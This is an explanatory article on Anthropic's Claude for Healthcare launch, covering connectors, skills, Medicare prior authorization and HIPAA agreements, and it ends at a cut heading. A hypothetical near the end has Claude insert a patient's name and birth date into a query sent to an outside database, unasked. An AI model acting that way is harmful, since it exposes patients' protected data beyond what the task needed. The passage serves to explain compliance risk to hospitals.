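# Claude for Healthcare and the January 2026 Expansion of Claude for Life Sciences

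## The January 2026 announcement and the health system it serves

Claude for Healthcare is a set of tools and contract terms that lets hospitals, insurers and health-technology companies use Claude, Anthropic's family of AI language models, for medical and administrative work. Anthropic announced it on Sunday, January 11, 2026. The same day, the company introduced links between Claude and people's own health records and added features to Claude for Life Sciences, its product for biologists and drug developers. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare, expands life science features* that Anthropic had timed the news for the start of the J.P. Morgan Healthcare Conference in San Francisco. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Health on January 7, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green.

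Anthropic launched the life-sciences offering first, in October 2025, with links to six scientific platforms, including PubMed, an index of biomedical articles, and Benchling, where laboratories keep their experimental records. That release mostly served research that precedes trials in people. The January announcement followed, and Anthropic held a livestream on January 12. Anthropic's *The Briefing* (2026) lists a half-hour keynote and a half-hour customer panel.

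Sources differ on when the phone connections became available. On January 11 Anthropic promised links to Apple Health and Android's Health Connect "this week", while Kahn wrote "next week". Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) lists them under January 12. Neowin's *Claude can now read your health data and give you personalized insights* (2026) reproduces a January 20 company post announcing that all the record connections were available in beta. MacRumors' *Claude AI iPhone App Can Now Connect to Apple Health* (2026) described the rollout as still in progress on January 22. Most users who wanted the feature probably got it around January 20.

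### The four parts

Anthropic built the healthcare tools for providers (the hospitals, clinics and clinicians that deliver care) and payers (the insurers and public programmes that pay for it). Most of the tools are connectors, which let Claude query an outside database during a conversation. One gives Claude access to the coverage rules of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Another looks up ICD-10 codes, the standard codes for diagnoses and procedures, and a third searches the national registry of providers. Anthropic also added two agent skills, which are folders of written instructions for a particular kind of task. One helps programmers work with FHIR, the standard format for exchanging health records. The other is a sample procedure for reviewing a request for prior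 authorization, a payer's approval of a treatment before the patient receives it. It is a template that each payer has to adapt to its own policies and working habits.

A hospital can do little with such tools unless it may also show Claude a patient's chart, which is restricted by HIPAA, the US law on the handling of patient information. *The HIPAA Privacy Rule*, from the US Department of Health and Human Services, defines protected health information (PHI) as medical records and other individually identifiable health information. The rule applies to health plans, to the clearinghouses that pass data between plans and providers, and to providers that conduct certain transactions electronically. It also covers contractors. The Congressional Research Service's *The HIPAA Privacy Rule* explains that a company must sign a business associate agreement before it processes claims or analyses data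 for a hospital. Anthropic's "HIPAA-ready" access is a configuration of Claude that comes with such an agreement. Whether information counts as PHI depends on who holds it as well as on its content, so a blood-test result in the hospital's files stops being PHI when it is a copy that the patient keeps on her own phone.

For individuals, Anthropic connected Claude to four sources of personal health data. HealthEx gathers a person's records from different providers, Function arranges laboratory tests, and Apple Health and Health Connect hold readings from phones and other devices. Claude can use them to summarise a medical history, explain a test result in plain language or suggest questions for an appointment.

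The new tools extended Claude for Life Sciences from laboratory work towards clinical trials and regulatory paperwork. They include connectors to ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry of trials, and to Medidata, a company with data on past trial enrolment and trial-site performance. A sample skill drafts a trial protocol, the document that sets out a trial's question, participants, measurements and statistics. Laboratory scientists also gained access to new resources, such as ChEMBL, a database of bioactive compounds.

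The plans on which Anthropic offered these parts differed:

| Part | Intended users | Availability at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare connectors and skills | Providers, payers, health-technology companies | Subscribers, including Pro, Max, Team and Enterprise |
| HIPAA-ready access to the Claude app | Organisations that handle PHI | Enterprise |
| Personal health records | Individuals in the United States | Pro and Max, in beta |
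| New life-sciences connectors and skills | Researchers, drug and device companies | Subscribers, including Pro, Max, Team and Enterprise; Medidata also requires its own customer account |

Pro and Max are subscriptions for individuals, while Team and Enterprise are for organisations. A hospital clerk with a Pro subscription could ask Claude what Medicare requires before a knee replacement, because those rules are public. Her hospital would need the Enterprise plan and the agreement that goes with it before she pasted in a patient's chart. Anthropic's *HIPAA-ready Enterprise plans* still excludes Team and all individual plans. Since July 14, 2026, eligible organisations have been able to accept the agreement and switch on the HIPAA-ready configuration themselves.

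### "Not new models or even new products"

In an interview for Fierce Healthcare's *JPM26*, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of biology and life sciences, said of the launch, "These are not new models or even new products." He said Anthropic was announcing a coherent set of connectors to the tools that health professionals and scientists already use. However, the same article lists "models trained specifically for healthcare and life sciences tasks" among the features of Claude for Healthcare, and attributes the list to Anthropic.

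Kauderer-Abrams's version fits the record better. Anthropic's log shows no model launch in January 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, the newest model at the time, was released on November 24, 2025, and its successor on February 5, 2026, so a hospital that signed up in January got the same Claude as other customers. In the announcement, Anthropic credited improvements in Claude's "general intelligence" and cited medical test scores for the general model. Anthropic may well have included medical and scientific tasks in that model's training, which would make the phrase about specially trained models imprecise rather than false.

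The phrase "or even new products" is harder to accept, because the HIPAA-ready Enterprise plan was new, and the log lists it as a new offering on January 12. Executives told Fierce Healthcare that healthcare organisations could now use Claude with PHI "for the first time". That slightly overstates the change, because some customers had signed agreements before December 2, 2025 that covered the API, the interface through which programmers build Claude into their own software. From January, a hospital could also give its staff the ordinary Claude app on those terms.

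Because the launch did not depend on a special model, Anthropic could also change the underlying model. It released Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5 between February and September 2026. Test results for Opus 4.5 therefore describe Claude for Healthcare at launch and are a poor guide to the Claude a hospital uses in December.

### Patients, providers and payers

An American patient usually deals with two organisations when she is ill, a provider and a payer. The provider treats her and bills the payer. The payer decides whether its rules cover the treatment and pays its share, and the patient pays the rest.

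Many different payers do this work. In 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Health Care Coverage and Spending* (2026), about 183 million people had private group insurance, mostly through an employer, and 47 million had a private policy bought directly. Medicaid, which the federal government and the states run jointly for people on low incomes, and a related programme for children together covered 69 million. Medicare covered 63 million, including some disabled people under 65. These groups overlap because one person can have two kinds of cover. About 27 million people had no health insurance.

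Medicare accounts for more of the country's health spending than its enrolment suggests. It paid $1,118 billion of the roughly $5.0 trillion spent that year, or 22%, while patients paid 11% out of pocket. In traditional Medicare the government pays and regional contractors handle the claims, while in Medicare Advantage a private insurer provides the cover under CMS's supervision. The American Hospital Association's *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024* puts enrolment in these private plans at about 35 million in 2026.

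Medicare Advantage requires approval in advance, known as prior authorization, far more often than traditional Medicare does. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health-policy research organisation KFF, counted 1.7 requests per Medicare Advantage member in 2024. Traditional Medicare had about two per hundred beneficiaries, because it requires approval only for a short list of services. Insurers use the requirement to check that care is medically necessary and to hold down costs. It creates paperwork for providers and can delay or deny care that patients need.

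### One knee replacement, from request to appeal

A hypothetical 70-year-old woman with arthritis in one knee belongs to a Medicare Advantage plan. Her surgeon recommends a total knee replacement. The plan requires prior authorization, so the surgeon's office has to find out which rule applies and prove that she meets it.

The rule depends on where she lives and who insures her. CMS publishes national coverage determinations, which apply everywhere, and local ones, which its regional contractors write. Local rules govern this operation, and CMS's *0185-Total Knee Arthroplasty* (2020) lists policies from seven contractors. Since 2024 Medicare Advantage plans have had to follow the same criteria as traditional Medicare, with some room to set their own where Medicare's are incomplete. Under its policy for Oregon and Washington, the insurer and hospital group Kaiser Permanente uses the local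 contractor's rule for Medicare members and its own criteria for commercial members. A neighbour of 60 with an identical X-ray and insurance through her job could therefore have to meet different criteria.

Next comes the evidence. CMS's *Major Hip & Knee Replacement or Reattachment of Lower Extremity* tells providers what the medical record should contain when the reason for surgery is advanced joint disease:

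- an X-ray or other scan showing damage such as a narrowed joint space or bone touching bone;
- pain that limits what the patient can do, for example by interfering with daily activities or preventing sleep;
- a reasonable attempt at treatment without surgery, typically for three months or more, such as anti-inflammatory drugs and supervised physiotherapy;
- continuing difficulty with daily activities in spite of that treatment.

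CMS warns against notes that only state a conclusion. "Failed conservative therapy" is not enough, because the reviewer needs to see what the patient tried and for how long. Much of the work in prior authorization is finding such details in a long chart and comparing them with the rule.

The office sends the request with the relevant notes and codes, including 27447, the billing code for a total knee replacement. Under CMS's *Prior Authorization API*, the plan can approve the request, deny it for a specific reason, or ask for more information, which insurers call pending the request. Healthcare Dive reported that, since the start of 2026, Medicare Advantage and other federally regulated plans have had seven calendar days for a standard request and 72 hours for an urgent one. Suppose the physiotherapy notes are missing. The plan asks for them, the office finds them, and the plan approves the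 operation as an outpatient procedure.

The federal government's glossary entry *Preauthorization* cautions that a plan's prior approval "isn't a promise" that it will cover the cost. In this case the operation goes well, but the surgeon admits the patient for one night, and the hospital submits a claim (its request for payment) for an inpatient stay. The plan accepts that she needed a new knee but denies the claim because it disputes that she needed to be an inpatient.

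Such disputes are common. In traditional Medicare, CMS estimated that 43.6% of payments for major hip and knee replacements and a related procedure were improper in its 2024 reporting period, a projected $546.7 million. Medical necessity accounted for 92.8% of the improper payments, and the main error was billing care as inpatient that should have been billed as outpatient. Missing or insufficient documents accounted for about 6%. Under Medicare's "two-midnight" benchmark, an inpatient stay usually qualifies for payment if the admitting clinician expects the patient to need hospital care across two midnights and the record supports that expectation. A shorter stay can still qualify because of the patient's circumstances, such as other illnesses or the risk of a complication. If this patient has a heart condition that worried her surgeon, the appeal may depend on a sentence about it in the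 notes.

An appeal in Medicare Advantage starts with the plan. CMS's *Reconsideration by the Medicare Advantage (Part C) Health Plan* allows 65 days from the date of the denial notice to ask for a reconsideration. The plan then has 60 days to answer a payment dispute, 30 days to answer a standard request for treatment not yet received, and 72 hours to answer an urgent one. If the plan upholds any part of its denial, it must automatically send the file to an independent reviewer. Medicare.gov's guide, *Appeals in Medicare health plans*, lists three further levels: a decision by the Office of Medicare Hearings and Appeals, usually from an administrative law judge, then the Medicare Appeals Council, then a federal district court. The hearing and the court each require a minimum amount in dispute.

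The plan could also have refused before any surgery, and there are good national figures for that kind of denial. KFF found that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in full or in part in 2024, or 7.7% of the total. Patients and providers appealed 11.5% of those denials, and insurers at least partly reversed their decisions in 80.7% of the appeals. *Where prior authorization stands* (Becker's, 2026) gives a higher denial rate of 12% and a lower reversal rate of 67% for 2025. The 2025 data come from a new reporting requirement, so the change from 2024 may not be a trend.

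KFF gives two possible explanations for a high reversal rate. The insurer may have been wrong to refuse, or the first request may have lacked a document that the appeal supplied. The patient had to wait in both cases. A larger unknown is how many of the roughly 3.6 million denials in 2024 that nobody appealed would have been reversed. If they resembled the appealed ones, most would have been, but people probably appeal when their case is strong, and the figures don't show how much weaker the other cases were.

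## Connectors and agent skills

Connectors and agent skills change what Claude can do without changing the model. A language model is a very large set of numbers that a company sets by training the model on a great deal of text. Connecting Claude to a database or giving it a skill's instructions does not change those numbers. If a hospital disconnects the database or deletes the instructions, Claude loses the abilities they added.

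Web search covers the whole internet, so the top result for a Medicare question may be a clinic's advertisement or an old copy of a rule. A connector queries one chosen source, often with separate fields for details such as the state or document type. In the knee replacement case, Claude could use a connector to find the Medicare policy and follow a skill's instructions to compare each requirement with the chart, but it would still have to read both and compare them correctly.

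### How a connector call works

Connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 and many other companies have adopted. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project that maintains it, reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits in July. Each call involves the model, the app in which the person is using it, and a server that gives access to the database. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes the exchange, which runs like this:

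1. The app asks the server which tools it offers. The server returns a list with each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the fields it accepts.
2. The app gives Claude this list along with the user's question. If a tool looks useful, Claude writes a request that names the tool and fills in the fields.
3. The app sends the request to the server, which runs the search and returns the result as text or labelled data.
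4. The app passes the result to Claude, which uses it in an answer or makes another request.

A simplified request to the CMS server, for a magnetic treatment of the brain, might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "search_lcds",
  "arguments": {
    "keyword": "transcranial magnetic stimulation",
    "state": "California"
  }
}
```

"LCD" stands for local coverage determination. A correct result would be L37086. Noridian, Medicare's contractor for California, Nevada, Hawaii and some Pacific territories, announced this LCD in *Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation (TMS) Local Coverage Determination (LCD) Finalized*.

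If Claude writes a date in the wrong format, the server returns an error, and Claude can correct the request and resend it. Mistakes in content are harder to notice. If Claude enters the wrong state, for example, the server returns a valid result for that state. The standard recommends, but does not require, that apps show users which tools Claude is calling and let them refuse a call.

The July 2026 version of MCP dropped the opening handshake between app and server, so each request now carries everything the server needs to answer it. That makes it easier for an operator to spread requests over many machines. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced a gradual rollout across its products.

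### Who runs the servers

Scripps AI Enablement's catalogue entry *CMS Coverage MCP* lists Anthropic as the supplier of the CMS connector, but the server probably belongs to another company. In *MCP Connectors for Healthcare and Life Sciences Data Sources*, deepsense.ai, which builds AI systems for other businesses, says it built the connectors for CMS, ICD-10 and the provider registry. All three have deepsense.ai addresses, which suggests the company also runs them. The PubMed server has a claude.com address. Anthropic's *fhir-developer-skill* lists the addresses for CMS, the provider registry and PubMed in its guide to anthropics/healthcare, the company's public code repository for this work.

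The operator of a connector's server receives whatever Claude writes in a query. A search for "knee arthroplasty, Oregon" reveals nothing about a patient, but Claude could include a name or a detail from her chart. Under Model Context Protocol guidelines, apps should show users the contents of a request before sending it, partly to prevent such leaks. Whether a hospital's agreement with Anthropic covers an outside server depends on the contract.

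### Four databases and their limits

The CMS connector searches the Medicare Coverage Database, which CMS's *How to Use the Medicare Coverage Database* (2023) describes as a repository of what traditional Medicare does and does not cover. It holds national and local determinations, proposed local rules, and articles that give the billing codes for a rule. CMS lets any program query the database for free, though some parts require the user to accept licences from medical and hospital associations. A clerk could find the same documents on the CMS website, so the connector mainly saves time.

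deepsense.ai's guide, *CMS Coverage Connector*, limits the tool to Part B, which pays for doctors' services and outpatient care. It excludes inpatient hospital services, Medicare Advantage plans, Medicaid and private insurance. For the knee patient, Claude could probably find the local rule on when surgery is justified, which her Medicare Advantage plan has to follow. It could not find criteria that the plan had added, and it would get little help with the dispute over her overnight stay.

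The ICD-10 connector searches a stored copy of the 2026 codes for diagnoses and inpatient procedures. Many entries are headings too general for billing. *ICD-10 Codes Connector* gives the example of E11, type 2 diabetes. The connector rejects it for billing, and Claude can then suggest a more specific code such as E11.22, for diabetes with chronic kidney disease. Claude cannot determine from the code list whether the patient has kidney disease. The list also lacks surgeons' billing codes such as 27447, for a total knee replacement, because they belong to a separate system owned by the American Medical Association. The government revises ICD-10 every October, so the copy goes out of date unless its operator replaces it.

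The third connector searches the National Provider Identifier (NPI) Registry, which gives each provider a ten-digit number. Anthropic's *Using the NPI Registry Connector in Claude* describes a tool that searches for providers, another that opens a provider's record, and `npi_validate`, which only does arithmetic. The standard check doubles the first, third, fifth, seventh and ninth digits, then adds the digits of those results to the other four digits. It then adds 24, and the tenth digit must bring the total to a multiple of ten. For 123456789 the total is 67, so the last digit must be 3. This catches any single mistyped digit, but 1234567893 passes even if no provider has that number.

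Opening the full record shows whether the number exists, but providers supply the information in the record themselves. Anthropic's tutorial suggests asking whether a provider is "actively licensed", which the registry can't establish. It can supply a licence number, which a hospital should then check with the state board that issued it.

PubMed is the only one of the four that holds research. According to Anthropic's *PubMed*, Claude can search citations, read abstracts and find related articles. It can read the full text only of articles in PubMed Central, a free archive. For other articles, it may have to rely on an abstract that omits side effects or gives little detail about the participants. PubMed also indexes both weak and strong studies, and a study can show that a treatment works but not whether a patient's insurer will pay for it.

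### One treatment under two Medicare rules

Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) uses magnetic pulses to alter activity in part of the brain. Doctors mostly use it for depression that has not responded to drugs, and some use it for obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). Medicare's local contractors disagree about when to cover it.

Optum's *Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* (2025), a health-services company's summary of the Medicare policies, shows that traditional Medicare's coverage of transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) for OCD depends on where the patient lives. Policy L34869 covers it if a psychiatrist orders the treatment and the patient has not improved after two drugs, taken for at least eight weeks, and at least eight weeks of psychotherapy. Policy L34522, which applies in other areas, classes TMS for OCD as not medically necessary.

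L34522 is stricter than L34869 in some respects, but it requires less prior treatment for severe depression. It requires only one failed drug, or an inability to tolerate such drugs. L34869 normally requires two failed drugs from different classes, and it also requires psychotherapy. A severely depressed patient who had tried one drug and no psychotherapy could qualify under L34522 but not L34869.

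To answer either OCD patient, Claude would check for a national rule, find the contractor for her state and search that contractor's policies. The search returns the policy's number, title and effective date, but reading the criteria may be harder. Anthropic's *CMS Coverage*, the connector's directory entry, lists eight tools, including `get_ncd` for opening a national determination, but none with an obvious name for opening a local one. deepsense.ai's guide also describes full-text retrieval only for national documents. The company's *Connectors Overview* counts 14 tools, so some version may be able to open local policies. Otherwise Claude has to open the policy on the CMS website, or the user has to paste it in. Claude might instead fill in the criteria from memory, so the user should check that it had the policy's text.

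A third patient has the same illness and private insurance through her job. The OCD policy of Evernorth, part of the insurance group Cigna, covers a first course of 30 to 36 sessions of deep TMS, a form that uses a different coil. Patients must be adults and meet conditions including at least two failed drug trials. The CMS database doesn't include this policy because it contains Medicare's rules, while private insurers publish their own. A search there would return Medicare policies or nothing, and an empty result would not mean that Evernorth refuses to pay, so Claude needs the insurer's own document. Anthropic allowed for this in January, when it described Claude checking requests against "custom policies" as well as Medicare's.

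### How Claude loads a skill

A skill is a folder with a text file called SKILL.md, which gives the skill's name, a short description of when to use it, and then the instructions. The author can put longer reference material and small programs in separate files. At first Claude receives only the name and description of each installed skill. When a request matches a description, Claude reads the main file, then opens the other files if the task requires them. A hospital can therefore install many skills without filling Claude's limited working space with unneeded instructions.

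Because a skill is mostly ordinary text, a hospital can read it, correct a mistake and see the effect on the next request. Claude can still overlook or misapply a skill's instructions, as it can any others. A skill does not supply live data, but its instructions can direct Claude to connectors that do, as in the sample prior authorization skill.

In May 2026 the anthropics/healthcare repository included that skill, labelled as a demonstration, as well as skills for drafting trial protocols and working with FHIR. Programmers can install them with a short command in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

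### The FHIR skill and a faulty blood-pressure reading

FHIR divides a health record into units called resources. A Patient resource describes a person, an Encounter describes a visit, and an Observation describes a measurement or finding. The standard specifies which fields each resource must have and which values some fields can take. Two hospitals that follow it can exchange a test result without writing special software for each other's records.

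Anthropic's *FHIR Developer Skill* helps programmers build software that follows these rules. Its main file covers required fields, permitted values, error codes and common mistakes. Four reference documents give longer examples and cover topics such as access permissions. The skill also includes a small program that sets up a new project. It applies to release 4 (R4) of the standard.

Suppose a programmer asks Claude for software that receives blood-pressure readings from a clinic, and the clinic sends this one:

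```json
{
  "resourceType": "Observation",
  "status": "done",
  "code": {"text": "Systolic blood pressure"},
  "subject": {"reference": "Patient/123"},
  "valueQuantity": {"value": 142, "unit": "mmHg"}
}
```

A person can read this easily, but it is not valid FHIR. HL7, the organisation that publishes the standard, requires every Observation to have exactly one status from a fixed list. In R4, the list includes "preliminary", "final" and "entered-in-error", but not "done". A doctor needs to know which status applies before acting on a reading. Following the skill, Claude should write software that rejects the record with the message "Invalid status 'done'" and error 422, the web's code for a request that is readable but breaks a rule. The clinic can then change the status to "final" and send the record again. If the status is missing, the software should return the same error code with a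 message that the field is required.

The skill's sample program checks the status but not the `code` field, which identifies the measurement, although the skill's table of required fields includes both. If a programmer copied the sample unchanged, the software would accept a reading of 142 with no indication that it was a blood pressure. Claude should add the missing check if it follows the rest of the instructions. Even then, the software would accept a reading filed under the wrong patient, or 142 typed instead of 124, because both records would still be valid FHIR.

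### Tracing an answer to its source

Anthropic's *Transform healthcare from insight to action* tells customers that Claude's answers "can be traced back to the source". This is useful because a clerk can check a cited passage much faster than she can search for it. If she finds the passage at the link, she knows that Claude did not invent it, but she still has to decide whether it is the right document and whether it supports the answer.

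Claude could accurately quote and link to L34869 but still be wrong about a patient whose state follows L34522. It could also cite a proposed policy that has not taken effect, or misread the correct policy. For example, the depression criteria in L34869 begin with several alternatives joined by "or", followed by an "and" that adds a psychotherapy criterion. If Claude missed the "and", the patient's request could fail even though the quotation was real and the link worked.

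The clerk can also check the record of tool calls. If Claude answers a Medicare question and the app shows no call to the CMS server, the answer came from somewhere else, perhaps from its training. Anthropic's page has no figures on how often a cited source supports Claude's answer. Before relying on a cited policy, the clerk should at least compare its insurer, region and effective date with the patient's case, then read all the criteria.

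## What "HIPAA-ready" means

A hospital needs a business associate agreement (BAA) before it lets Claude compare a patient's chart with a coverage policy, and Anthropic's HIPAA-ready configuration comes with one. "HIPAA-ready" refers to that agreement and a group of settings. It doesn't mean that the US government has approved Claude or that a hospital using it will comply with the law. The agreement doesn't cover agent skills or the data that connectors send to other companies, both of which were central to the January launch.

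### Covered entities and business associates

The health plans, clearinghouses and providers that HIPAA applies to are called "covered entities". The US health department, HHS, counts Medicare, private insurers, dentists, pharmacies and nursing homes among them. Their contractors are "business associates" if the work involves PHI. HHS's examples include an accountant whose work for a clinic involves patients' details and a transcriptionist who types up a doctor's notes. Organisations that fit neither definition don't have to comply with HIPAA.

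A company becomes a business associate through the work it does, whether or not it has signed anything. HHS applies the definition even to a cloud company that stores encrypted records and has no key to read them. The definition excludes a "conduit" such as the postal service, which only carries PHI, but Claude has to process the contents. A hospital also doesn't need a BAA to send a chart to a specialist who will treat the patient, or a claim to the patient's insurer. Anthropic is neither a treating provider nor an insurer, so a hospital that wants Claude to read charts needs a BAA.

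A BAA must say what the vendor may do with PHI, forbid any other use or disclosure unless the law requires it, and require the vendor to protect the data. If the hospital learns that the vendor has seriously broken the contract, it must take reasonable steps to fix the problem and, if those fail, end the contract if possible. Some HIPAA rules also bind the vendor directly, so the government can pursue the vendor as well as the hospital. A January 2024 version of Anthropic's agreement includes payment information in PHI, so an unpaid bill naming a patient counts even if it mentions no diagnosis (Anthropic, 2024).

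### Ready, compliant and certified

"HIPAA-compliant" properly describes the conduct of a hospital or a vendor, though software can make compliance easier. A hospital could sign Anthropic's agreement, choose every setting correctly and still break the law if an employee asked Claude to summarise a neighbour's chart out of curiosity.

Anthropic kept to this distinction in its announcement, which referred to "HIPAA-ready products" and "HIPAA-compliant organizations", but some of the press did not. The Decoder reported that Anthropic was offering "HIPAA-compliant AI tools", and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Adds Features for Doctors, Patients in Health Push* (2026) also called the new offering compliant.

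There is no official certificate of HIPAA compliance. HHS's *Are we required to certify our organization's compliance with the standards?* says that certification is not required. The department's security rule does require covered entities to evaluate their own security periodically, and they may hire an outside firm to do it. However, HHS does not recognise private certifications, and it can find a violation at an organisation that holds one. HHS's *Instead of entering into a contract, can business associates self-certify* (2002) says that a vendor's certificate can't replace the contract. An outside audit may still give a hospital useful information about Anthropic's security, but it has no legal standing as proof of compliance.

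### How the agreement changed from 2024 to 2026

Anthropic was signing BAAs before it launched Claude for Healthcare. In September 2024, it offered them only for the API, and only to customers who qualified for zero data retention (ZDR), under which Anthropic does not store inputs or outputs after Claude responds. The BAAs did not cover any version of the Claude app, including Enterprise, so a hospital could use Claude on patient records only through software it had built or bought.

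Agreements signed after December 2, 2025, almost six weeks before the announcement, can cover both the API and the Enterprise plan. A hospital with an older API agreement has to sign a new one before its staff can use the Enterprise plan with PHI.

The version of April 1, 2026 added a HIPAA-configured form of the API that does not require ZDR, according to Aptible, which sells hosting for healthcare software. Customers still had to apply. That month, Anthropic's *Business Associate Agreements (BAA) for Commercial Customers* said only that the company "may provide" an agreement after reviewing the customer's use case.

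Under the self-service process that began in July, only an Enterprise account's Primary Owner, its most senior administrator, can accept the agreement. The Primary Owner downloads the agreement and an Implementation Guide, which contains the authoritative list of covered features, then clicks "Accept and enable HIPAA". Enabling HIPAA resets some of the organisation's settings to their defaults, and nobody can reverse it from the settings. Anthropic does not negotiate the terms of this version, so a hospital with its own lawyers and standard contract may prefer to go through Anthropic's sales team.

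Anthropic's instructions for the API are inconsistent. According to its *API and data retention*, an eligible customer accepts the standard agreement online and the protections apply at once. But in its current list of covered features, Anthropic tells API customers to sign the agreement and then contact the company to have the service switched on.

### What the agreement covers in December 2026

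Once a hospital has enabled HIPAA, each feature of Claude has one of three statuses. Some features are available even though the agreement does not cover them, so staff can't assume that an available feature is safe to use with a patient's chart.

| Status | Claude app on a HIPAA-ready Enterprise plan | HIPAA-ready API |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | Chat, with its projects and artifacts (documents or small programs that Claude makes); voice; web search; research; file creation and code execution without access to outside websites | Ordinary messages, including web search, memory and prompt caching; token counting; computer use |
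| Available but not covered | Skills; data sent to third parties through connectors, company-wide search or Claude in Chrome; Claude Code and Cowork without further steps | Data sent to third parties through external MCP servers |
| Unavailable | Claude Slides and Claude Docs | Batch processing; stored files; the Skills API; code execution; web fetch |

A feature covered in one product may not be covered in another. For instance, Claude can run a small program on patient data in the app, but not through the API's code-execution tool.

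In April 2026 Anthropic listed skills as covered on the Enterprise plan, but it now lists them as available and not covered. The change may have come as late as the summer or autumn, because a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs that describes the self-service activation introduced in July still lists skills as covered. Skills are now off by default in organisations that have enabled HIPAA, although an administrator can turn them on.

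This creates a problem for the sample prior authorization skill, which Anthropic designed to compare patient records with coverage rules. An insurer can install it and try it on invented patients, but Anthropic tells customers to process PHI only with covered features. The agreement covers ordinary chat, so an employee could probably paste the skill's instructions into a chat or project instead of installing them. A programmer could probably do the same in an API message. The insurer should confirm this with Anthropic, and Claude would no longer load the right instructions automatically.

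The exclusion for connectors applies only to data that leaves through the connector for another company. The chat itself remains covered. A hospital can use the CMS connector to look up a Medicare policy and keep the patient's chart in the chat, because the search needs no patient details. With a connector to a system that holds patient records, Claude may have to send a name or record number to find the right file. The hospital then needs a suitable agreement with the company that runs that system.

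The status of connectors on the API is unclear. Anthropic's list of covered features shows external MCP servers as available, with the customer responsible for data sent to them. But its API documentation marks the "MCP connector" as ineligible, which should mean that the API rejects requests that use it. The two entries may refer to different arrangements, one in which Anthropic's servers contact the database and another in which the hospital's software does so and passes the result to Claude. A developer would need to check the Implementation Guide to be sure.

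The API also does more than the app to prevent mistakes. If a programmer at a HIPAA-enabled organisation tries to use most ineligible features, the API rejects the request and returns an error identifying the feature. In the app, Anthropic turns some uncovered features off by default and leaves the rest to the hospital's administrators. But the API won't necessarily stop a programmer from including a patient's name in a template for Claude's answers. Anthropic stores these templates for up to 24 hours without the protections it applies to messages.

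### Zero data retention and the 30-day rule

HIPAA does not require zero data retention (ZDR), and Anthropic no longer requires it for most covered uses. Its HIPAA-ready services use encryption, access controls and audit logs to protect the data it keeps. ZDR doesn't apply to ordinary chat in the Enterprise app. Those chats are kept for the retention period the hospital chooses, unless a user deletes them sooner.

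Even under ZDR, Anthropic keeps the results of its automated safety checks, and it may store inputs and outputs where the law requires it or to combat misuse. If its systems flag a session, it may keep the contents for up to two years. The same exception applies to HIPAA-ready services.

ZDR has become less attractive because Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for its strongest models, as part of its safety work. The rule applies to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 and their 5.1 and 5.2 updates. Anthropic calls them "Covered Models", which is confusing here because the name refers to the retention rule, not to coverage by a BAA. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)*, a hospital can use them with PHI through the HIPAA-ready API, in Enterprise chat, and in Claude Code and Cowork with the right configuration.

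A hospital that signed up in 2024 and still relies on ZDR can't use these models unless Anthropic specifically authorises it. The hospital can turn on 30-day retention for one workspace, but Anthropic warns that the agreement does not cover that workspace. To use Fable on patient records through the API, the hospital should move that work to a HIPAA-ready API organisation. The same organisation can't also have ZDR, so a hospital that wants ZDR for other work needs a separate one.

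### Buying Claude through a cloud company

A hospital may already keep its records with Amazon, Google or Microsoft and have a BAA with that company. It can often buy Claude there too, but the responsible company varies with the product:

- **Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed service on Google Cloud:** Amazon or Google processes the data, and Anthropic's agreement does not apply. The hospital has to check its agreement with the cloud company.
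- **Microsoft Foundry:** Anthropic's own agreement can cover Claude here, if the hospital also has the HIPAA configuration enabled on its Microsoft subscription.
- **Claude Platform on AWS:** Anthropic processes the data and does not offer HIPAA readiness, even though the hospital buys the service through Amazon.

The two Amazon products have similar names, and confusing them could be expensive. The 30-day retention rule for Fable and Mythos still applies when a customer buys through a cloud company. On Bedrock and Google Cloud's Agent Platform, the retained data stays within the cloud company's environment, which may satisfy a hospital that objects mainly to sending records to another vendor. Organisations whose rules prevent them from sending data through Anthropic's own services can also run its desktop app through these cloud companies.

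### A nurse's personal account

A nurse who pastes a patient's chart into her personal Pro account to get a summary for the next shift may cause a HIPAA violation. Anthropic does not offer a BAA for Pro, and HHS considers it a violation when a covered entity uses a cloud service to process or store electronic PHI without one. HHS once reached a settlement with an organisation that had put the records of more than 3,000 people on a cloud server without a BAA.

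One pasted chart is a much smaller matter, and the hospital may not know about it. The hospital would probably still be responsible for the disclosure, because HIPAA treats the nurse as part of its workforce. An Enterprise agreement would not cover the disclosure, since it applies only to the Claude organisation that accepted it and not to an employee's private subscription.

Anthropic could also have duties. A cloud company that handles PHI for a hospital must follow the HIPAA rules even without a contract. If it did not know about the PHI, it has a defence as long as it corrects the problem within 30 days of when it knew or should have known, and was not wilfully neglectful. If the patient had pasted her own copy of the chart into her own Pro account, HIPAA would not have applied, though other laws might have.

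### Patient details in a connector query

A clerk at another hospital, which has enabled HIPAA, asks Claude for research on an unusual complication. Claude writes a query that includes the patient's name and date of birth, and the app sends it to the company that runs the database. The agreement covers the clerk's chat with Claude, but not the transfer to that company.

Whether the hospital has broken the law depends on who received the query and why. The transfer may be lawful if the recipient is a vendor with its own BAA covering the task. If the recipient runs a public database and has no agreement with the hospital, the disclosure is probably a violation. It was also unnecessary, because the search would have worked without the name.

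It is less clear who is to blame. Anthropic makes administrators responsible for how staff use connectors. This is partly supported by HHS's guidance on cloud services, which says a vendor is not responsible for failures "attributable solely to" the customer. But here the clerk asked a general question and Claude added the name. The guidance, last reviewed in January 2023, was written for cases where customers fail to set up their own security controls, so it doesn't settle who is responsible when the vendor's software determines what to send. A hospital can avoid most of the risk by turning off connectors it doesn't need and telling staff to check each query before it goes out.

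### A missing setting for Claude Code

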